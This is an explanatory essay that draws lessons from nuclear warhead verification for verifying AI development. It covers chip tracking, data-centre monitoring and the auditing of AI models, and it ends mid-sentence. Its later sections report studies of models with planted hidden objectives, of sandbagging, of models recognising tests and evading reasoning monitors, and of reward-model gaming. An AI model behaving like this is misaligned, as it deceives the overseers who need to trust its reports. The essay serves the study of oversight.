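Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that an inspected warhead is identical to a reference warhead. Some proposals for checking AI chips also draw on cryptography.

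The practical scheme comes from Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors on the far side. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel, so bubbles from several exposures add up. The detectors contain no electronics that anyone could tamper with.

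The two sides first agree on a total, say 1,000 bubbles, which is what a detector would show if nothing stood in the beam. Dense parts of a warhead stop more neutrons, so the detectors behind them gain fewer bubbles. The host knows the design and can work out how many bubbles each detector will gain. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up the difference:

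bubbles preloaded + bubbles gained in the inspection = 1,000

Here is an invented example with three detectors. In the fake, the host has replaced a dense part with something lighter.

| Detector | Preload (secret) | Gain behind the real warhead | Total, real | Gain behind the fake | Total, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,150 |
| B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
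| C | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,100 |

If the warhead is real, the inspector sees about 1,000 bubbles in every detector. The inspector could have predicted that, and so learns nothing about the design. Counts would scatter around 1,000 by about 32, the square root of the total. The host has to include this normal random scatter in the preloads, because otherwise the inspector could work out from the amount of scatter how many bubbles came from the inspection. With the fake, detector A's count is 150 bubbles too high, nearly five times the normal scatter, so the inspector rejects the warhead.

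A dishonest host might preload the detectors to suit the fake, with 450 bubbles in detector A. The inspector can catch this by making the host offer two sets of preloaded detectors, one for the reference warhead and one for the inspected warhead, and then choosing at random, at the last moment, which set goes where. If the inspector swaps the sets, detector A shows 850 bubbles behind the reference warhead and 1,150 behind the fake. The host therefore has an even chance of being caught in each round and a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five rounds. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95 percent.

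This protection, like the random choice of plutonium cans to measure, works even if the host is cleverer than the inspector. But it depends on a well-designed procedure, and on the detectors and the reference warhead being genuine. The host also has a reason to be honest, since the totals for a fake reveal something about how it differs from the real warhead.

### What the experiments have shown

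*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea with a row of seven detectors and an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles. The "warhead" was a covered pattern of aluminium and steel cubes, each about 5 cm across.

| Object under the cover | Chance that an identical object would match as badly |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47 percent |
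| Pattern reversed from left to right | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3 percent |

The identical object passed, and three of the fakes clearly failed. The fourth fake would fail if the inspector rejected any object with a chance below 5 percent, but pass if the cutoff were 1 percent. Philippe and colleagues recommend repeated tests or a stricter criterion for such cases. They used no nuclear material and tested the objects from only one direction, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show that it would work on a warhead.

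Researchers at MIT have developed a different method, in which the host hides the design behind a foil of secret composition. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, showed in an experiment that it was feasible. Isotopes such as uranium-235 strongly absorb neutrons of certain energies, which differ from one isotope to another. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so arrival times show which energies were absorbed and therefore which isotopes the neutrons passed through. The inspector sends a neutron beam through the foil and the reference warhead, then through the foil and the inspected warhead, and compares the results. Since the inspector doesn't know how much the foil absorbed, the readings don't reveal how much uranium is in either warhead.

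Kowitt and colleagues have since built a barrier for this method without digital electronics. It consists of about 500 ordinary parts such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to check individually, and the secret signal passes through only 15 of them. The device counts the neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds after each pulse, when uranium-235 absorbs them strongly, and between 95 and 105 microseconds, when it doesn't. It shows the inspector only these two counts. Their ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which has had most of its uranium-235 removed. The difference was six times the uncertainty, so chance would produce a difference this large only about once in a billion trials.

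This is a strong result for an easy test. Kowitt and colleagues compared simple plates at opposite extremes of enrichment, and have not yet tested plutonium, a realistic warhead shape or a fake with the right material in the wrong arrangement. The neutron source was unsteady, so they based the result on the two days when it was steady. They acknowledge that someone could still tamper with the simple parts, or with the detector and cables around them.

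These methods need to be tested as much for how well they protect the design as for their accuracy. Another MIT scheme protects the design partly by using a detector with a single pixel, which can't form an image directly. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) studies the mathematics of reconstructing an object from such measurements. If an inspector could reconstruct a warhead this way, the scheme would reveal its design.

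Interest in this work extends beyond the United States. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines a zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning. More than 25 states take part in a partnership on disarmament verification that began in 2014, and a United Nations group of experts is due to start work in 2027. But no state has tried to confirm that another has dismantled its warheads under an arms control agreement, so nobody has used any of these devices on a warhead in a real inspection.

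### How to know that the reference is real

A zero-knowledge comparison can show only that two objects are the same. If a host presented ten identical fakes and the reference was an eleventh, every detector would show 1,000 bubbles and all ten would pass. Inspectors therefore still face the initialisation problem, but only for the reference warhead instead of for every warhead.

Glaser and colleagues propose that inspectors choose the reference warhead at random from those on active duty. A state that relies on its missiles to deter attack is unlikely to put dummies on them, and it could not know in advance which warhead the inspectors would pick. This is a sensible argument, but it relies on the host's motives rather than on a measurement. It is weaker for a type of warhead the state has already retired, because there may be none left on active missiles, and a warhead of another type won't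 match.

Once inspectors have chosen a reference, they must make sure nobody swaps it before or between inspections. A review by Sandia National Laboratories (2015) found that this would add significantly to the work of maintaining continuity of knowledge. Inspectors would have to rely on seals, cameras and guarded stores inside the host's buildings. In the 2009 exercise, such measures had obvious weaknesses after only a few days, and a real host would have years to look for more.

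A weapons engineer could probably settle the matter by looking inside the reference, but that would reveal the design. The IAEA might avoid this problem by joining the process later. *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Hibbs, 2024) suggests that states could create a separate body to account for the warheads and remove or mask any trace of their design before the agency receives the material. The agency could then weigh and seal the material as it does elsewhere, but it would have to take that body's word that the material came from warheads.

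## Proposals to verify AI development through computing hardware

Warhead inspectors have to check an object without learning its design. Inspectors of AI development would face a similar difficulty, because anyone who copies a trained AI system's files has the system. Most proposals for checking AI agreements therefore start with computing chips, which an inspector can count without reading any files.

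*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification system of each kind: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, on-site inspections under the American-Russian treaties, and the network that monitors for nuclear tests. Weaker predecessors had missed serious violations, as in Iraq. This comparison slightly favors the strong systems, because it can't include violations that nobody has discovered. Baker's more useful observation is that the strong systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA, for instance, inspected only research reactors before it inspected whole national nuclear industries.

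He concluded that checking chips need be no harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed, on two conditions. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the work done on them, and governments would have to start a modest inspection system that they could expand quickly. Engineers have since produced detailed designs, but governments have done less. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures for how much computing they used, and that none had an independent technical way to check those figures.

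### Why chips

Specialised chips are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium and enriched uranium. Developers use thousands of them to train an advanced system. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces their supply to a handful of companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory used with them.

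Prospectors kept finding new uranium after 1946, but chip factories have to be built, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for the best AI chips will remain infeasible for some years.

Large data centres are also easy to spot. Ten thousand H100s (data-centre chips from the American company NVIDIA that researchers use as a yardstick) draw about 10 megawatts, and the building needs large cooling equipment. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, location and allocation of compute among the things verifiers could check now or soon.

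Chips are harder to inspect than plutonium in two ways. They leave no dust that shows how they were used, so an inspector can't swab the walls of an empty server hall to learn what ran there. The same chip can also do permitted work one day and forbidden work the next. Finding all the declared plutonium in its store shows that none of it is in a bomb, but finding every chip in its rack doesn't show what the chips have been used for.

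### A regime in layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, each meant to be able to catch a violation on its own. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months.

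The proposals started from an IAEA framework, and their questions are recognisably about correctness and completeness. The correctness questions are whether the operator did the work it declared and whether that work was allowed. The completeness questions are whether the operator has run undeclared work in a declared data centre or hidden a whole data centre. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so the regime is only about as good as that check.

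*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a longer list of verification mechanisms, with an estimate of how soon each could be ready. The table combines these estimates with those of Baker and colleagues and of Ansari.

| Method | What it can reveal | What the inspector has to know | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and site visits | Chips missing from declared sites | How to identify chips and spot dummies | Feasible now, given access |
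| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | What data-centre cooling looks like | Works for large sites |
| Records of chip use | Chip time that no declared job explains | How AI training works | Billing records exist; full training records would need new rules |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | False records | AI engineering and computer security | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
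| Network taps | Undeclared data passing between chips or leaving the site | Networking and hardware security | Designs only |
| Power sensors | Large amounts of undeclared work | How much power each kind of job should use | Meters exist; the analysis needs research |
| Security features in chips | Undeclared work on any chip that has them | Chip design | Commercial versions, probably too weak to stop a state |
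| Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Whatever staff know or let slip | Questioning, and enough AI to notice an evasion | Usable now, reliability unclear |

The methods ready now need the least expertise, and they mostly show where chips are. Finding out what the chips did takes more expertise and more new equipment.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Under such an agreement, owners would first declare every AI chip and its location. Factories would report each new chip, and inspectors would visit data centres and check the serial numbers of a random sample. Cameras would monitor the data centres between visits. An inspector could do most of this without expertise in AI.

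A trusted server could also verify roughly where a chip is by sending it a question that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km, because no signal can travel farther than that and back in that time, even at the speed of light. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies, since another machine could then reply in its place.

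Enforcing export controls on AI chips is a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video tours of a data centre, with an auditor directing the camera, as a fairly established check of medium strength. Comparing a buyer's declared use of the chips with its line of business is less intrusive but weak. Such enforcement could become the modest early system that Baker wanted.

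Finding undeclared data centres is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s has cooling towers or large water-cooled plant on an unusually small building, while a site with 1,000 can use the same rooftop chillers as a hotel or hospital. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. These results come from one open study, so intelligence services may do better. The results also assume that the owner isn't hiding anything, and a determined state may make detection harder by building underground.

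### Records and re-running a sample

Operators would log every job, including its code, its data and periodic copies of the partly trained system, called checkpoints. The log would account for chip time as a nuclear plant's ledger accounts for plutonium. Inspectors would add up the declared jobs, compare the total with what the chips could have done, and check whether the difference is large enough for a forbidden training run.

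Even when the operator is honest, the official amount of computation in a training run may not match the amount the chips performed, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run that officially took 10²⁵ operations (additions and multiplications) actually took 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator who falsely claimed to have repeated that much could hide 5 × 10²⁴ operations of other work.

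To test the log, inspectors would pick segments of the declared work at random and repeat them, starting from one checkpoint and checking whether they reach the next. Suppose a training run used 10,000 chips for 290 days, and the log divides it into 1,000 segments, 5 percent of which are false. The inspectors would need to repeat 59 segments for a 95 percent chance of finding a false one, which would take 1,000 chips about 170 days. Dividing the run into 100,000 segments would reduce the time to less than two days, but the operator would have to save 100 times as many checkpoints.

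This random choice works against a cleverer operator for the same reason that it works with cans of plutonium. The weak point is the test that follows. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might forge checkpoints that pass the test without doing the work between them, and that inspectors would need further tests to detect the forgeries. Someone who has never trained a large system would struggle to design those tests, just as the inspectors at Tarmiya could not recognise a kind of plant they had never worked in. Baker and colleagues expect computer-security researchers to be the most useful recruits, but these specialists told them that the problem was unfamiliar. They usually assume that the chip's designer, its manufacturer or the owner of the data centre is honest, and here a government might have all three working together.

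The repeated work would also have to run on a separate cluster that both the operator and the inspector guard and supervise, because the operator won't send its secrets to the inspector's computers and the inspector won't believe results from the operator's. Nobody has yet built a cluster for this purpose.

### Watching the network and the power

The Trilateral Initiative never settled how each party could be sure that the other hadn't tampered with a shared device. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way round this for data centres. Each side uses its own electronics, and only light passes between them. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains the idea in simplified form:

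1. A piece of glass splits the light in each fibre that leaves the data centre, so both sides get a copy of the traffic.
2. The inspector's computer, which stays inside the building, turns each portion into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data are.
3. The operator calculates the same hashes and checks that the inspector's computer sends out nothing else of substance.
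4. The inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator brings the original files to a sealed room on the site.
5. Computers belonging to both sides repeat the calculation there, and only a verdict leaves the room.

The equipment also has to rewrite parts of the messages and change their timing, because an operator could otherwise smuggle data out in the gaps between them.

If n random checks all pass, the inspector can be 95 percent sure that less than 3/n of the traffic is false. For example, 300 passed checks put the limit at 1 percent. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre.

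That is convenient, but it has the same problem as inspecting large reprocessing plants, where a small percentage is a lot of plutonium. If traffic were proportional to work, 1 percent of the traffic from a site with 100,000 chips would be the output of 1,000 chips. Traffic isn't proportional to work, though, because a training run can go on for months inside the building and send nothing out until it ends. The taps are therefore better at stopping the results from leaving than at detecting the run. Adding taps between the chips would help, but Baker and colleagues say the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips.

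Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device for their design to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers were still deciding on a plan for small demonstrations. Cankaya and colleagues' design assumes that inspectors know where the data centres are. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft describing a similar system, sets aside hidden data centres as a mainly political problem.

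Power meters are simpler. An inspector who knows how much power the declared jobs should use can notice when the chips use much more. Baker and colleagues expect sizeable margins of error, so this method would catch only large undeclared jobs.

### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could keep its own signed record of what it ran, so nobody would have to infer this from cables and meters. The H100 already has some of the technology needed. It can block software that its maker hasn't approved, and it can run a calculation in a sealed area and certify the result. But according to Ansari, this did not yet work for jobs that use many chips at once, as all large training runs do.

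The bigger doubt is whether such features would withstand attacks by a government that owns the chips and has years to break them. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security component with a laptop in 2020. A manufacturer can't repair a flaw in silicon after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters on chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have them. He thinks the hardware that treaties would need most is generally the least mature.

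He also argues that inspectors need only a chip that shows when somebody has tampered with it, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than one that nobody can tamper with. That standard is sensible, but it requires inspectors to visit often enough to check the chips.

### Asking people

Large AI projects employ many people who could report a violation. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 percent. If a state limited the secret to 30 carefully chosen people, the chance would fall to 26 percent. The state could also watch them closely. AI is also taking over more of the engineering, so fewer people need to know the secret.

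Inspectors could interview staff as well as wait for them to come forward, and a national intelligence service could gather information without the host country's permission. None of these methods requires new hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work beside a company's employees, question them and examine the machines could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. The American inspectors who lived at Votkinsk relied on such access. The argument is persuasive for known laboratories, but physical access doesn't help with undisclosed sites, and it requires companies to let outsiders see their most valuable secrets.

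### A training run that needs fewer chips every year

Agreements on AI usually need a threshold, so that inspectors can ignore small computers. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed that figure. A chip like the H100 delivers roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so with 10,000 of them:

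time = 10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed to train an equally capable system by a factor of three each year. After two years, the run would need a ninth as much, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. About 1,100 chips could finish it in the same 290 days, or the original 10,000 could finish it in 32 days. Either way, the run would be legal because it uses far less compute than the threshold.

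It is uncertain how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. The newest compilation, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), uses an estimate that it halves every 8.4 months (plausible range 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. That estimate comes from 231 language models dating from 2012 to 2023, so the evidence is fairly old. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found a median fall of about tenfold a year, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold, but it calls its method quite unreliable.

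| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after two years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (the assumption above) | 1,100 | 25 months |
| 2.7-fold (halving every 8.4 months) | 1,400 | 28 months |
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the range) | 3,100 | 4 years |
| 6.3-fold (fast end of the range) | 250 | 15 months |
| 10-fold (median of the direct comparison) | 100 | 1 year |

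At the central rate, the site needed for the run shrinks in a little over two years from one that satellites can usually find to one that resembles a hotel. To keep up, the treaty's threshold would have to fall to 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations after two years and 1.9 × 10²⁴ after four. The number of places to watch would rise steeply. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

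Nuclear inspectors have never had to deal with anything like this. If better bomb designs had the same effect on plutonium, the significant quantity would fall from 8 kg to 1.1 kg in two years.

A cheat might gain less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most efficiency improvements depend on scale, and that those that help equally at every scale add up to less than tenfold. If so, a small secret project would benefit less from new methods than a large open one. But a training run of 10²⁵ operations is large enough for the European Union's AI Act to presume that the resulting general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

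Baker and colleagues accept that no regime can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments understand each new capability and prepare defences before it becomes cheap. Governments that needed more time to prepare could restrict chip production or the expensive experiments that lead to better methods. This approach is reasonable, but its aim is much more modest than that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons indefinitely.

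### Scattered chips and old chips

An operator could spread the 10,000 chips over 100 shipping containers, each drawing about as much power as an ordinary commercial building. Training has required the chips to be close together, because they constantly exchange corrections to the system they are training, but this requirement is loosening. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained systems with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. These systems are small by frontier standards, but the methods are improving quickly.

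Scher and Thiergart would track chips and treat searching for the buildings that house them as a supplement, because if inspectors know where every chip is, it matters less how the operator arranges them. They also suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, since text is small enough to send over the slow connections, but it could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within a year.

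The new training methods weaken this limit too. A system with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has 20 gigabytes of corrections to share, which takes 20 seconds over a connection of 1 gigabyte a second. Training becomes very slow if the groups exchange corrections after every step, but if they do so once every 500 steps, the delay averages 0.04 seconds a step and hardly matters. *If you can't trust, then verify* speculates that scattered training might suit inspectors, who could re-run one group's work without using the whole data centre, but nobody has shown this.

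Tracking new chips does not cover those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 clusters of the size in the example, though one owner is very unlikely to have all these chips.

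Accounting for chips made before tracking began is like checking North Korea's first nuclear declaration, when inspectors had to establish what had happened before they arrived. Chip inspectors could compare sales records with declarations, reward informants and ask intelligence services for help. If new chips are tracked reliably, nobody can add to the hidden stock, so inspectors have to account for the old chips only once. Better training methods keep making those chips more useful, so they won't gradually stop mattering as ageing equipment would in other fields. Meters built into new chips also won't record what the old ones do.

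### Work that looks harmless

A limit on training also does not cover what developers can do afterwards. They can let a finished system work longer on each problem, which often improves its answers. They can copy abilities from a larger model into a smaller one, add to a model they trained below the limit, or train that model further while staying under the limit. Ansari lists these as loopholes.

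Counting everything that large numbers of chips do, not only training, would close this gap for big operations. Baker and colleagues include large-scale use of finished systems in their scheme. But this broader approach rules out one of the cheaper options, which is to prevent training with slow connections, because those connections are designed to let finished systems keep running.

Training and ordinary use are hard to distinguish from outside because both use the same arithmetic. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. If the software misclassified 5 percent of jobs of either kind, and a data centre ran 10,000 jobs of which 10 were forbidden, it would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 500 permitted ones. The software achieved its accuracy with users who weren't trying to disguise their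 work. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could disguise training by making it perhaps 20 percent slower, a delay that a government would readily accept.

One proposal is to let an inspector read the code once while meters record the job. Afterwards the inspector goes back to the code only if the readings change. This should work for jobs that run the same way for months, but less well in a laboratory that changes its methods every week.

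An inspector who could classify every computing job perfectly would still know only that a run was training and how large it was. The number of operations is a much less reliable indicator of danger than the weight of a plutonium stockpile, and Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules that would prevent harm as a separate, unsolved problem. Determining whether a particular system is dangerous requires testing the system itself.

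## Examining AI systems that may be more capable than their examiners

Examiners of an AI system have some advantages that no nuclear inspector had. The system is a file, so they can copy it, give it the same task ten thousand times, change one word and try again, and restart it with no memory of earlier attempts. With enough access, they can also record every number it computes.

North Korea's government knew how much plutonium it had separated, but an AI developer may not know how its own system will behave. Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can yet reliably read a system's aims from them. An outside examiner therefore has to learn both what the company hasn't disclosed and what it hasn't discovered.

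### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how good examiners are by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the hidden aim of getting high scores from a "reward model", a program that grades answers during training, even where the grading was faulty.

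They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed faults in such scoring programs, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It exploited the other five as well, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim rather than 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim in conversation.

Four teams that knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had its internal numbers and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included questioning the model, searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that researchers can try to interpret. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

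This is some evidence that access matters, but only one team worked without it, and all the teams examined the same model. The training data also contained documents describing the faults, so a team that searched it could find direct written evidence of them, much as inspectors in Iraq did when they seized the progress reports. If a model developed an aim by accident, its training data might contain no such documents. The teams also didn't face a reasoning gap, because the model was much worse than they were at planning a deception.

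Later studies replaced the human examiners with AI. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI agent, which found the aim in 13 percent of its attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised this to 42 percent. Ten independent attempts would have a 75 percent chance of at least one success, but somebody would still have to recognise a correct report among the ten.

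For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. Their auditing agent did best with tools that tried many different prompts on the model from outside. Tools for examining its internals sometimes helped, but less. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to expose than models that had learned it from examples, and further training against confessing made models harder to expose. The success in 2025 may therefore be partly due to how Marks and colleagues planted the aim.

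Examiners also need to know whether a system is hiding its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on certain tests. A second team could not reliably tell which models were doing this. When a model convincingly imitated a weaker one, its answers contained little evidence of sandbagging.

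The second team had more success getting the models to perform. After training on even one correct example of the task, the sandbagging models showed their full ability. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. But an examiner who only wants to know how dangerous a system could be can train it this way without first deciding whether it is sandbagging.

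### Measuring the cost of a capability gap

The auditing studies did not vary how much less capable the examiner was than the system it examined. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how this gap affects the outcome from games in which language models play a "Guard" and its opponent, "Houdini".

The estimates use Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A model gains points by beating others, and more points for beating a stronger one. The general ratings in the study come from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The difference between two ratings predicts how often the weaker side wins:

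chance that the weaker side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A 200-point rating gap gives the weaker side a 24 percent chance of winning, and a 400-point gap gives it 9 percent. But a model that people prefer in conversation may not be as good at catching a liar, so the study also rated the models within each game and estimated how those ratings rise with the general rating.

In one of the games, Mafia, six players talk and vote on whom to eliminate, and one of them is secretly a killer who removes a player each night. Skill rose roughly in line with the general rating, and faster for the villagers than for the killer, so general improvement helped detection more than deception. That is encouraging if both sides improve together, but less so if the guard stays well behind.

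The study also considers a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The table gives the estimated chance that the best such chain succeeds when the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the killer from the discussion | 13.5 percent |
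| Debate | Convince a judge of the right answer while the opponent argues for a wrong one | 51.7 percent |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames | Defeat the opponent in a simulated conflict | 9.4 percent |

The guard does much better in Debate, where it has the truth on its side and the judge only has to compare two arguments.

Splitting a gap into a chain of smaller steps doesn't always help, because every step has to succeed. With the plain formula, if a gap of 400 is split into two steps of 200, each step succeeds 24 percent of the time and both succeed about 6 percent of the time, which is worse than taking one step. If the rules of a game favour the guard by 400 points, one step succeeds 50 percent of the time, two steps succeed 58 percent of the time, and four steps succeed 52 percent of the time.

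These figures are a warning about large gaps, not forecasts for a real guard. The models played short games, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that changing the number of players in Mafia could change the result. A real guard might also get several chances. If it has an independent 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, it has a 65 percent chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. This would help against a slow theft of secrets, but not if the first undetected attempt does irreversible harm.

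### Judging safety research

An examiner who lacks the necessary expertise could ask another AI system for advice. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, because developers hope to automate such research and good judgement is hard to check.

Experienced researchers compared the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs about which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

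Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that newer models did no better. Two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. Both might do better with more effort. The test also counts agreement with people as success, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever they were wrong. A high score could therefore show that a model matches human experts, but not that it surpasses them.

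### When a system recognises a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. An AI system that can tell a test from ordinary work could likewise behave better during the test, whether or not anyone intended it to.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, looks for signs of this in the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. Its safety report from September 2026, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, calls reasoning about how somebody will grade or reward the answer "verbalized metagaming". A revision six days later added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

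The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But the system card (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026) reports more signs that the model recognised evaluations. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model recognises more of its tests.

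Test results can be much weaker evidence of good behaviour when a system can recognise the tests. Suppose a system misbehaves in one ordinary task out of 1,000, and an examiner gives it 3,000 test tasks. If the system can't recognise them, the chance that the examiner sees no misbehaviour is 5 percent. If it recognises nine out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, the chance rises to 74 percent. The examiner could compensate by running ten times as many tests, but would have to know how often the system recognises them to work out that number.

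Training may make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. As this training progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader preferred over what users asked for. Such a model may do well on any test whose grader it can identify.

Examiners can make tests more realistic or study records of ordinary use, much as outside researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. For the most advanced systems, that use often takes place inside the company before any release, so outsiders need the company's permission to see the records.

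### Checking a proof without being able to find it

In mathematics, a weak examiner can already check the work of a much stronger prover. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (*Understanding AI*, 2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove this statement about prime numbers since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. But the community behind Lean, the language the proof was written in, certified it the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

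A proof can be very hard to find even when it is easy to check. Most people would take a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. The check doesn't depend on the ability or honesty of the person who suggested those numbers.

Lean extends this to whole proofs. The part that decides is a small program called the kernel, which works roughly as follows:

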